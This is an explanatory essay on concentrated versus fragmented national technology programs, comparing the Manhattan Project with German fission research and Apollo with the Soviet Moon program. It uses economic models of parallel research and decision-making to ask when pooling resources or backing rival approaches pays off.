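# Concentrated and fragmented national technology programs: the atomic bomb, the Moon race and the comparison with AI

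## What makes a national technology program concentrated or fragmented?

Governments sometimes pay for a technology that no existing industry can supply, and these programs can be concentrated or fragmented. In a concentrated program, one authority controls the budget, allots scarce materials and can settle technical disputes. In a fragmented program, several organisations pursue the same goal with separate resources, and no authority can make them share them or stop work. The best-known comparisons are between American and German work on nuclear fission during the Second World War, and between the American and Soviet attempts to land people on the Moon in the 1960s.

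The Manhattan Project was the American effort to build an atomic bomb. The Army took charge of it in the summer of 1942, and *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010), puts its spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two more on Japan in August. German physicists had started sooner. The Uranverein, or "Uranium Club", was a loose network of institutes that studied fission from 1939 to 1945, for the German Army Ordnance Office until early 1942 and then for the Reich Research Council. Its members were exploring possible uses of nuclear energy, and when Germany surrendered they had neither a bomb nor a working reactor.

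NASA, the American civilian space agency, ran Apollo to meet President Kennedy's May 1961 goal of a Moon landing before the end of the decade. Two astronauts walked there on 20 July 1969. The Soviet leadership approved a competing landing only in August 1964. The Soviet plan depended on the N1, a heavy rocket from Sergei Korolev's design bureau. A design bureau, or OKB, was a Soviet organisation under a chief designer that designed weapons, rockets or engines and competed for state contracts. The N1 failed in all four of its launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, and the government suspended the program in 1974.

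Writers on the atomic bomb and the Moon race have both concluded that the side that pooled its resources won. *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) examines Germany's last reactor experiment, which used 664 uranium cubes and fell short. It cites records of about 400 more cubes that belonged to a different German group, and concludes that pooling would have brought the Germans much closer to a working reactor. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar explanation, describing German resources as "distributed and not gathered". For the Moon race, *Revisiting the U.S.-Soviet space race* (Erickson, 2018) contrasts NASA's coordination of private contractors with the feuding Soviet chief designers and their overlapping, often unfinished projects. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) offers the bomb as a reference case for artificial intelligence.

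That lesson is too hasty, because the winners had other advantages. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the whole German nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, which makes the Manhattan Project between 200 and 500 times larger, depending on the currency conversion. It also argues that Germany never started a bomb program. If so, the wartime comparison is between a construction project and a research project. Even combined, Germany's uranium cubes were a modest supply. *A note on German uranium stores* (Reed, 2019) estimates that all 1,064 weighed about 2.5 tons, while the first American reactor held 5.6 tons of uranium metal and a good deal more in other forms, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the German design needed less uranium. In the Moon race, the Soviet Union started three years late and, by Erickson's account,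 spent far less in absolute terms.

Organisation could still explain part of both results. Judging how much requires a definition of "pooled", because the word combines three things that can vary separately.

### Money, disputes and routes

One factor is control over money and materials, which a program can lack even when it has a single sponsor. The Uranverein had one sponsor at any given time, but Koeth and Hiebert describe three groups, in Berlin, Gottow and Leipzig, that each ran their own experiments and competed fiercely for limited supplies. The Army Ordnance Office put Kurt Diebner in charge, though he held the lowest service rank open to an academic. The Soviet state owned every design bureau and factory, but it had no single budget for the Moon program either. Space projects drew on the same military funds and organisations as missiles, and senior officers thought a Moon rocket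 was a waste.

A program can have a procedure for reaching decisions but no power to make the losing side comply. The clearest example is a Soviet dispute that *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) reconstructs from archives. In July 1962 a commission of dozens of experts considered which engines the N1 should use and voted unanimously for the option that Korolev favoured. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, refused to build them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to reconcile the two men by inviting them and their wives to his dacha, but failed. Glushko then lobbied for a competing rocket, and a later government decree gave him and another chief designer, Vladimir Chelomei, money to work on it.

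The American bomb effort had a milder form of the same trouble in the summer of 1942. Civilian scientists and the Army ran parallel organisations, and Gosling notes that there was no way to settle disputes between them, which also weakened the project's claim on scarce materials. In September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had just built the Pentagon, and a small Military Policy Committee oversaw him. Within two days Groves had obtained a higher priority rating for materials and moved to buy a production site that his predecessor had hesitated over. In November the committee dropped one of the competing methods, the gas centrifuge, from its production plans, and the method's backers could not go ahead with a plant of their own.

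A program can have competitors without being fragmented. Apollo had plenty of rivalry too, but most of it came before NASA awarded the contracts. The winning firms then chose and supervised their own subcontractors. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* compares Glushko to a NASA contractor who loses a competition and carries on with his own version anyway.

The remaining question is how many technical routes a program pursues. A concentrated program can pursue several at once, although the word "concentrated" suggests a bet on one design. In May 1942 the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders had four ways of making bomb material, could not tell which was best, and recommended pushing all four towards production. After the centrifuge was dropped, three went ahead at full scale. Managers use the term "parallel approaches" for two or more technical routes to one goal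 that a project develops at the same time because nobody knows which will work. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) takes the Manhattan Project as its case. Such a strategy insures a project against the failure of any one route, but the project also pays for routes that turn out to be unnecessary.

Below, each of the four cases counts as having one authority only if the same leadership controls the program's resources and can enforce a technical decision.

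| | One main route | Several routes |
|---|---|---|
| **One authority** | Apollo: one rocket and one landing plan | Manhattan Project: three methods of enriching uranium, plus plutonium |
| **Several authorities** | Uranverein: heavy-water reactors, which separate groups designed and tested | Soviet Moon program: rival rockets, and separate projects for flying around the Moon and for landing on it |

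Some of these placements are matters of judgement. A few German scientists worked on enriching uranium throughout the war but never got beyond experiments. The Army Ordnance Office's choice of a heavy-water reactor in May 1940 shaped most of the German program. The N1 was always the largest Soviet effort, and the competing heavy rocket never flew. The American bomb project belongs in the bottom right cell for the summer of 1942 and moved up only when Groves arrived.

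With those caveats, the two winners share a row but differ in the number of routes they pursued, and the same is true of the two losers. Four cases cannot prove that authority made the difference, because money and timing varied greatly along with it. But they do not support the idea that the winners won by committing to a single design.

### Two materials for a bomb

Deciding what counts as a separate route to a bomb requires some physics. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits, or fissions, and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction. The most useful natural material for this is uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235 or an artificial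 substitute.

Isotope separation, or enrichment, means raising the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so separating them relies on their difference in mass, which is about 1%. Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. The electromagnetic method fires charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. Thermal diffusion works because the lighter molecules tend to collect near a hot wall.

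Gaseous diffusion and centrifuges separate isotopes so slightly in one pass that engineers have to chain hundreds or thousands of stages together. The electromagnetic method separates them well but handles only tiny quantities. Gosling reports a 1940 estimate that a single instrument of the time would have taken 27,000 years to collect one gram. This is why the American plants were so large. Ord attributes about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget to isotope separation.

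Using plutonium avoids the problem. Inside a nuclear reactor, some of the plentiful uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns first into neptunium and then into plutonium-239, which fissions at least as readily as uranium-235. Since plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used fuel, though the fuel is by then dangerously radioactive. According to Popp and colleagues, a reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of power. A 100-megawatt reactor would need about 80 days to make the roughly 6 kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb. Plutonium bombs have their own difficulties, chiefly in the detonation, but they require a large reactor instead of an enrichment plant.

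### Why a reactor needs a minimum of material

Fission releases fast neutrons, but uranium-235 captures slow ones much more readily. A reactor that burns natural uranium therefore needs a moderator around the fuel, a material whose light atoms slow the neutrons through repeated collisions without absorbing many of them. In the 1940s the two practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary one. Heavy water works better but makes up only about one part in 6,500 of ordinary water. Graphite is common but has to be extremely pure, because even traces of boron absorb too many neutrons.

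Whether the chain reaction continues depends on the multiplication factor k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. After n generations, N neutrons become N × kⁿ. A thousand neutrons dwindle to about 350 after ten generations if k is 0.9, and grow to about 2,600 if k is 1.1. At criticality, k equals 1 and the reaction sustains itself. Operators keep a working reactor at this point by sliding neutron-absorbing rods in and out.

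Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface of the pile, while fission produces them throughout its volume. A larger pile of the same shape has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller fraction of its neutrons. Below some minimum quantity of uranium and moderator, k stays under 1 however carefully the builders arrange the parts. This minimum is a threshold, the least amount of a resource that a project needs to produce any result at all. If two teams each hold half of the necessary material, neither can build a self-sustaining reactor. Dividing a few tons of uranium could therefore matter much more than dividing a research budget for chemistry, but only if the combined stock would have been enough for a reactor.

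### Propellants and engines for a Moon rocket

A rocket carries both a fuel and an oxidizer, the substance that lets the fuel burn without air. Engineers rate a combination of the two by its specific impulse, the change in momentum per unit of propellant. Per unit of mass, this is effectively the exhaust speed. For a rocket without stages, the ratio of starting mass to final mass is e^(Δv/v), where Δv is the speed the rocket must gain and v is the exhaust speed, so small differences in exhaust speed greatly change the mass needed at launch. Reaching orbit requires a gain of roughly 9 kilometres per second. Each ton that arrives, including empty tanks, requires about 20 tons on the launch pad if the exhaust speed is 3.0 kilometres per second, and about 15 if it is 3.3.

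On this measure, liquid oxygen with kerosene beats the alternatives, and liquid oxygen with liquid hydrogen is better still. But oxygen stays liquid only below about −183°C at normal pressure, so it boils away and crews cannot leave a rocket fuelled for long. Siddiqi notes that early versions of the Soviet R-7 missile took up to 20 hours to prepare. Storable propellants, such as nitrogen tetroxide with a hydrazine fuel, stay liquid near room temperature and ignite on contact with each other. They are less efficient and highly toxic, but a missile that uses them can stand ready for years. Designers who wanted to reach the Moon therefore had good reason to prefer different propellants, and so different engines, from generals who wanted to launch at short notice.

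Designers also had to choose between a few large engines and many smaller ones. The first stage of the American Saturn V had five engines, each with a thrust of about 690 tons, while the N1's had 30 of about 150 tons each. So many engines are hard to keep in balance, and the designers had to plan for one or two failing. A country could not easily switch between these designs, because a large engine took years to develop and few organisations knew how to build one. After Glushko refused, the job of building the N1's engines went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine.

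## When does it pay to pool resources, and when to back several approaches?

A program has to choose how many technical routes to pursue and which ones. Economists have modelled both choices since around 1960. Much of the early work came from RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, whose weapons projects rarely went to plan. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, looked at 24 weapon projects begun after the Second World War and found that only three ended up with the engine their designers had first chosen.

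### Testing several designs before choosing one

If nobody can tell in advance which design will turn out best, it can be cheaper to start several. Richard Nelson, another RAND economist, made the standard case for this in a 1961 paper, *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development*. His example, as Scherer recounts it in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), is an air force that wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and fly. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is a poor one, which will still work in the end but needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force builds some number of prototypes at the same time, then develops one good design, or a poor one if it has nothing better. Nelson's assumptions give these averages:

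| Prototypes | Cost ($ million) | Time (months) | Cost plus $1 million for each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

In Nelson's example, two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one. The second saves $50 million, but only if the first is poor and the second is good, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Its average saving is therefore $12 million, and it costs $10 million. A third prototype saves an average of $7.2 million, which is less than it costs. But it also makes the aircraft available sooner, and Nelson assumed that the air force would pay $1 million for each month saved, which makes three the best number.

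Scherer, who worked on the same problem at Harvard, points out that Nelson left out an option. The air force could build one prototype at a time and stop at the first good one. With up to three tries, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. It is better than building two prototypes at once only if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Parallel work is therefore useful mainly because it saves time, and it is worth most to a country in a race. Combining parallel and successive attempts can also be effective. In Scherer's calculations, where each attempt had a 1% chance of success, splitting the attempts into two rounds was substantially more profitable than making them all at once, and further rounds added little.

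All of this depends on learning early and cheaply, which Klein thought most projects allow. Serious problems with a jet engine could still turn up after $150 million of work, but a preliminary model costing $5 million to $15 million predicted the engine's performance much better than a design study. In 22 aircraft and missile programs, errors in the cost estimates shrank at a roughly constant rate as development went on.

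Scherer was less convinced. In a comment printed with Klein's paper, he agreed that engineers soon learn whether a design is feasible, but thought they usually learn about its reliability, running costs and military usefulness only near the end. He also guessed that less than 30% of the delays and overruns he had studied came from technical trouble that nobody could have foreseen or avoided. If he was right, there is less uncertainty for parallel projects to insure against. And a program that must build full-size plants to compare its options cannot drop the weaker ones cheaply. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) had already recommended parallel efforts only for projects that seek a large technical advance, have no clear favourite among the alternatives, and can build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

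### How much an extra route adds

Suppose a country has three routes to a technology, each with a 40% chance of working. If the routes are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.6³, or about 22%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 78%. Adding a second route to the first raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points, and adding a third raises it by another 14.

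Real routes often share a weakness. For example, every method of enriching uranium would have been useless if a bomb had needed hundreds of tons of uranium-235. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some obstacle defeats all three routes. Each route must then have a 50% chance of success when the obstacle is absent to keep its overall chance at 40%. The chance that at least one works is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³), or 70%. If the shared obstacle has a 50% chance, the same calculation gives just under 50%. At 60%, the routes all succeed or all fail, so funding more than one wastes money.

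If there is a 20% chance that a shared obstacle will block every route of the same kind, even a hundred such routes leave the chance of success at no more than 80%. Adding a route that relies on different assumptions or materials is better, even if it looks somewhat less promising by itself.

Extra routes also save time. Suppose that each of three routes will eventually work, but that its completion time is random and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three years. The probability that a given route is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/3). If the routes are independent, the probability that all three are unfinished is the cube of this, e^(−t), so the time until the first one finishes is exponentially distributed with a mean of one year.

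That result overstates the benefit of parallel work, because an exponential distribution sets no minimum completion time, so a route could in theory finish on its first day. If each route instead needs two years of construction followed by a random delay averaging one year, the mean completion time for a single route is still three years, but the first of three routes finishes after two years and four months on average.

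The calculation also assumes full funding for every route. If the program splits a fixed budget three ways and each route moves at a third of the speed, each takes nine years on average and the first to finish takes three on average, the same as if the program had backed only one. *Dynamic R&D Investment Policies* models a firm deciding between projects and finds that a firm on a tight budget should probably shelve its backup project once another is well ahead, and use the money to speed up the leader.

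### When a threshold makes division costly

Dividing resources can stop every project, not just slow each one down. Suppose a project needs at least 6 units of some material to produce any result, and the country has 10, enough for one project but not two. If two teams hold 5 units each, neither can run. With 20 units, two teams with equal shares can both run, and careful rationing would just about support a third.

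The table below combines this threshold with the earlier odds. It assumes that each project above the threshold has an independent 40% chance of working and that extra material does not improve that chance.

| Stock | Division | Projects that can run | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All to one team | 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 7 and 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 20 | All to one team | 1 | 40% |
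| 20 | 10 and 10 | 2 | 64% |
| 20 | 6, 6 and 6, with 2 left over | 3 | 78% |

Dividing a stock of material among several teams prevents success only if the whole stock would have been enough and no team's share is. If the whole stock is too small, as Germany's uranium may have been, pooling it doesn't help. If one team already has enough, the other teams' shares may be wasted, but the country still gets a working project.

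Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argue more generally, in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, that a society usually gains from supporting several uncertain projects unless increasing returns to scale are strong enough to outweigh the benefit of diversifying. A threshold is an extreme case of increasing returns, and it need not involve a physical material. In his comment on Klein, Scherer wrote that the best engineers were so scarce that it was often preferable to focus most of them on one approach. He had also seen managers become so overloaded with technical alternatives that their decision-making broke down.

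A threshold matters less if an attempt doesn't use up the input, because teams can then take turns. Two teams sharing 10 units of uranium metal this way would have a 64% chance of at least one success, the same as if they had worked side by side with 20 units. But they would need more time, and someone would have to make the first team hand the metal over.

Pooling makes sense when a project needs a minimum amount of a scarce input that only the combined stock can supply. Backing several approaches makes sense when it is uncertain which will work, when different things could make them fail, and when each still gets enough resources to make progress. A country can do both if it has enough to meet the minimum for more than one approach and an authority that can move resources to whichever is doing best. The Manhattan Project, Lenfle's case of parallel approaches, is the obvious candidate for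 a program that did both.

These rules are harder to apply to a real program, since nobody knows the probabilities in advance and the threshold may be a guess. More than fifty years after Nelson's work, another RAND study for the Air Force, Drezner and Simpson's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* (2017), still listed the conditions that favour parallel development as a subject for future research.

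### What rivals lose by hiding their results

Pursuing two approaches is worth less under rival teams than under one authority if the rivals keep their results secret. In Nelson's fighter example, if two teams each built a prototype in secret and went on to finish an aircraft, the first aircraft would arrive after 50.8 months on average, the same as when one air force builds two prototypes. But the total cost would be $180 million instead of $88 million, because nobody would compare the tests and stop the worse design. If the teams also depended on a scarce material, the team with the worse design would keep its share.

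Secrecy also leaves each team to repeat the other's mistakes, because rivals who share nothing can't learn from each other, whether they work at the same time or one after the other. Scherer notes that the case for parallel work is stronger when simultaneous projects can learn from each other and weaker when a later project could have learned from an earlier one.

Competing teams may also choose routes that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin prove this for a class of races in which the winner takes the whole prize. Suppose, for example, that the obvious route has a 40% chance of working, and that if both of two teams succeed, each is equally likely to win the prize. If both take the obvious route, they succeed or fail together, so each wins 20% of the time. A team that switched to an unusual, independent route with a 24% chance of working would win only about 19% of the time, so neither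 team switches. But if one did, the country's chance of getting the technology would rise from 40% to 54%. An authority that does not care which team wins would therefore order one team to switch, provided that the two routes cost about the same.

This model does not fit every rivalry. Teams inside a government often compete for budgets and influence as well as for the final prize, and people become attached to their own designs. Korolev and Glushko fell out because they wanted different engines, and there was never a risk that one would copy the other.

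### What independent deciders add

A rival team also provides a second opinion. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared how two extreme arrangements of fallible decision-makers affect the mistakes an organisation makes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several deciders can start a project, so an idea that one rejects can still go to another. If two deciders each independently approve a project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p).

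Suppose that each of two decision-makers independently approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If both must approve a project (a hierarchy), 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones go ahead. If either can approve it alone (a polyarchy), 91% of good projects and 51% of bad ones go ahead. The hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects but accepts fewer bad ones.

The better arrangement depends on which error does more harm. In a shorter paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz compare the two arrangements by looking at the projects on which the two deciders disagree. Only the polyarchy starts these projects, and both arrangements treat all others alike. Polyarchy is therefore better exactly when the disputed projects are worth doing on average. With the approval rates above, if one project in ten is good, polyarchy is better only if a good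 project is worth more than nine times what a bad one loses.

A workable route to a decisive weapon could easily pass that test. But a bad project does more harm than wasting its own budget if it takes scarce material from a good one, and when there is barely enough material for one project to succeed, both may fail. The basic model leaves out such effects, and Sah and Stiglitz accept that they can strengthen the case for hierarchy.

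Unpopular ideas gain the most from having many deciders. If each decider has a 10% chance of backing an idea, a hierarchy in which two must approve it will do so only 1% of the time, while at least one of ten independent funders will back it 65% of the time. A hopeless idea that is equally unpopular has the same odds. Ten funders who trained together and rely on the same advisers may also behave more like one, just as routes with a shared weakness fail together. Still, given how often experts misjudge new technology, giving unpopular ideas a better chance seems a stronger argument for rivalry than any saving of money. Nelson, whose paper was about efficiency, concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

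Competition can also make people work harder, but less dependably. Scherer, commenting on Klein, notes that a contractor with a rival may assign its best engineers to a project, or may move them elsewhere if it expects to lose. In one version of Dasgupta and Maskin's model, rivals spend more than is efficient for society because each has so much to lose from coming second, though a government at war might be willing to pay the extra.

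More also depends on one appointment when there is a single authority. Sah and Stiglitz compare a polyarchy, in which each decision-maker picks a successor, with a hierarchy, in which the person at the top picks both successors. The hierarchy more often ends up with two competent people, but also more often with two incompetent ones.

Some organisations can combine the two arrangements. For example, they can have two pairs of deciders and start a project if both members of either pair approve it. If each decider approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, as before, this system approves 74% of good projects and 17% of bad ones. Both rates are better than a single decider's, though each project may need as many as four reviews.

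A single authority could set up such a system internally by delegating decisions. Sah and Stiglitz argue that this does not always make central control the better choice, even though rivals cannot easily combine. In their view, an authority with the right to intervene is also obliged to intervene when circumstances call for it, and must collect the information to do so. Its delegates are as independent as real rivals only if it has firmly committed itself not to interfere. An authority that wants to move resources between routes cannot fully make that commitment, but it can guarantee each route a budget until an agreed test and choose between them only afterwards.

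## How did the Manhattan Project run several routes inside one program?

American work on an atomic bomb began as scattered university projects with little money and no deadline. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, and the first government grant, in February 1940, came to $6,000. It supported Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University, who hoped to start a chain reaction in a uranium and graphite reactor, then called a "pile". Other scientists each favoured a different method of separating isotopes. Jesse Beams built centrifuges at the University of Virginia, Alfred Nier used the electromagnetic method at the University of Minnesota, John Dunning worked on gaseous diffusion at Columbia, and Philip Abelson tried thermal diffusion at the Carnegie Institution. Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium at Berkeley in February 1941. Nobody had to choose among these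 routes while the research cost so little. Gosling notes that private foundations paid for most of it in 1939 and 1940.

The choice among routes became urgent in July 1941, when the MAUD Committee, which was studying nuclear weapons for the British government, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. The committee recommended gaseous diffusion on a massive scale and dismissed the other routes. Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime research office, took the findings to the president in October. Soon after the United States entered the war in December, Bush divided the work among three scientists. Harold Urey was responsible for gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, Ernest Lawrence for the electromagnetic method and plutonium, and Arthur Compton for chain reactions and the theory of the bomb.

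### Building before anyone knew what would work

By the spring of 1942 the next step was to build factories. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped Bush run wartime research, did not want to choose a single method. In a letter that Lenfle quotes, he explained that the methods looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays could make one finish six months or a year after another. Dropping some of them then might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

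The experts' changing preferences support his view. The British had wanted to pursue only gaseous diffusion. In the autumn of 1942 the American program chiefs considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method, until Conant dissuaded them. Weeks later a review group under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology toured the laboratories, ranked gaseous diffusion first, and doubted that Lawrence could make enough uranium-235 to matter. By the summer of 1944 even the British had given up on gaseous diffusion and favoured building more of Lawrence's machines. Choosing either method alone would have meant not building a plant that helped to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

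Nobody knew how much material a bomb needed. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was, expecting them to say within 25 or 50%. They said within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere from ten to a thousand guests, because he could not work out how large the plants should be.

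Groves chose to spend money to save time. If one method was good and another was promising, he thought the project should build both. He had promised to choose among the methods by the end of 1942, and the laboratories competed hard to have theirs chosen. After the November decision against the centrifuge, the three remaining methods went straight to full-scale production, without the usual pilot plants. On 1 December Groves told DuPont, the chemical company, to start designing and building facilities for plutonium production. A day later Fermi's pile, by then in Chicago, sustained a chain reaction for the first time, at a power of half a watt. Roosevelt approved $500 million at the end of the month.

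### What became of the first four routes

The centrifuge was an early favourite, but Westinghouse's model machine vibrated so badly in trials that its parts kept failing, and a production plant might have needed tens of thousands of machines. Development continued for about a year after the November decision, and accounts differ on how well it went. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Isotope Separation Methods* (2014) says the project never produced a workable model. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the project's own documents, says engineers tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed and pilot units came near the enrichment that theory predicted. Reed's account is more convincing because the physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Atomic Archive copy), also describes a successful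 pilot plant.

The Army ended its support for the centrifuge around January 1944. The centrifuge later became the standard way to enrich uranium, but the project's leaders were probably right to drop it during the war. A practical design came only in the early 1950s, when Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, working as prisoners in the Soviet Union, removed most of the friction by balancing the spinning rotor on the tip of a needle.

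Lawrence's electromagnetic separation method had a tiny output, because large numbers of charged atoms are difficult to produce and disturb one another's paths in a dense beam. Lawrence compensated by building on an enormous scale. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, each large "racetrack" held 96 vacuum tanks in the gaps of a giant magnet. The magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed more than 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead.

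The lack of a pilot plant caused problems at Y-12. Tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut down the first racetrack in December 1943, and the first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

The **gaseous diffusion plant (K-25)**, also at Oak Ridge, depended on a porous metal barrier that could withstand uranium hexafluoride, one of the most corrosive gases known. Construction crews poured the foundations before anyone could make such a barrier. A team at Columbia and the engineering firm Kellex worked on rival designs, and Groves eventually chose Kellex's. The building was half a mile long and held 2,892 processing tanks. Operators could not introduce the gas until January 1945.

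**Plutonium (Hanford).** DuPont built three reactors beside the Columbia River at Hanford, in Washington State. Each held about 200 tons of uranium and 1,200 tons of graphite. Popp and colleagues put the planned power of each at 250 megawatts, half a billion times the initial output of Fermi's pile. DuPont had preferred its own helium-cooled design, but it switched to the Chicago scientists' water-cooled one when it began to doubt that it could make the helium equipment work in time.

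The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, but its chain reaction stopped within two days because xenon-135, a fission product, was absorbing too many neutrons. DuPont's engineers had included many more fuel tubes than the design required, over the objections of scientists who thought the engineers too cautious. Filling the extra tubes raised the power enough to overcome the xenon, and Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, received its first Hanford plutonium in February 1945.

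### How rival plants became stages of one process

Groves had wanted K-25 to make fully enriched uranium by itself. In late summer 1943, still without a usable barrier, the project dropped the upper part of the planned plant, which would have done the most difficult enrichment. K-25 would now raise the share of uranium-235 to about 50% and pass the product to Y-12 for finishing. When the barrier problems persisted, planners lowered their expectations again, and engineers had to modify Y-12 to accept much less enriched uranium.

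The change was a response to trouble, but it also made physical sense, because the early and late stages of enrichment have different requirements. About 141 kilograms of natural uranium contain one kilogram of uranium-235. At 12% enrichment, which one of Y-12's early racetracks achieved, about 8 kilograms contain the same amount. An early stage therefore has to move a great deal of material cheaply, which diffusion does well. A late stage handles much less, and the electromagnetic method suits it because the equipment starts up quickly and holds little material. According to Smyth's report, those qualities matter more at that stage than size or power consumption.

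The plutonium chemists also ended up combining methods. Seaborg's team had studied several ways to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and DuPont chose one that used bismuth phosphate. A pilot plant at Oak Ridge then showed that bismuth phosphate worked well for the first separation but badly for concentrating the product. Hanford used lanthanum fluoride, the runner-up, for that step, and a peroxide method for the final purification.

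In 1944 Groves added a third enrichment plant, S-50, which used thermal diffusion as the first stage of uranium enrichment. Abelson later recalled, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, that "all it consisted of was three concentric pipes". Steam heated the inside, water cooled the outside, and liquid uranium hexafluoride filled a narrow space between. The lighter molecules rose along the hot wall, so operators could draw slightly enriched liquid off the top.

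Popp and colleagues report that the designers wanted only to raise the share of uranium-235 from the natural level of about 0.71% to 0.86%. A kilogram of uranium would then contain 8.6 grams of the isotope instead of 7.1, an increase of 21%. Because a tank at Y-12 could handle only a limited stream of charged atoms, raising the share of uranium-235 by a fifth would increase the amount the tank collected each day by about a fifth. A quantity that took six months to produce from natural uranium would take about five months (6 × 0.71/0.86).

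That is the most S-50 could have saved. It was not in use until early 1945 and supplied only part of the feed. Still, the uranium bomb had a deadline of 1 August 1945, and Popp and colleagues estimate that Oak Ridge had made just enough material for one bomb by the middle of that month, so even a few weeks mattered.

Running the plants in sequence took constant adjustment. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, coordinated a schedule that sent uranium from one plant to another as each came into service. According to Lenfle, a production committee concluded in February 1945 that the best order was S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. By April, K-25 was working well enough to confirm this order.

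### The Navy's contribution

Abelson developed thermal diffusion largely outside the main program. The Uranium Committee decided in 1940 that the method was not worth pursuing. He moved to the Naval Research Laboratory the next year because the Navy wanted atomic power for submarines and gave him more support. According to *More Uranium Research*, an Energy Department history page, he had lost all contact with the bomb program's leadership by the first half of 1942. Yet he was already making small quantities of uranium hexafluoride, which other enrichment groups also needed.

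The program's leaders looked at Abelson's results again. Bush and Conant received reports in the summer of 1942 and thought thermal diffusion would take too long. After meeting Abelson in January 1943, Bush encouraged the Navy to give him more support. A thorough review soon afterwards recommended expanding the work, but not replacing gaseous diffusion with it. These reviewers seem to have judged thermal diffusion as an alternative to the other methods. It was a poor alternative, and nobody had yet proposed using it as a first stage.

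Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, made that proposal to Groves in the spring of 1944, when both large enrichment plants were in trouble. Abelson was then building a plant of about 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Groves sent a team to inspect it, then gave the engineering firm H. K. Ferguson 90 days to get 2,142 columns running at Oak Ridge, using steam from K-25's power station. Two workers died at the Navy plant in September 1944 while trying to clear a blocked tube, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Philadelphia, PA*.

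Thermal diffusion survived because the main program did not control it. The Navy funded the research itself and had its own use for enriched uranium, so a series of lukewarm reviews could not end the work. The project also drew few resources from the other routes. If Abelson had worked for Groves, his project would quite possibly have been dropped, as the centrifuge was. Without the Navy's money, there would have been no nearly finished plant for Oppenheimer to point out in 1944.

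But the Navy could not have made a bomb with uranium containing 0.86% uranium-235, which was useful only to someone with other plants to enrich it further. Groves had those plants, as well as spare steam, a contractor and the authority to change what each plant received, and he didn't need to negotiate with a competing bomb project. An independent owner of Y-12 might have agreed to the same plan, but probably not as quickly.

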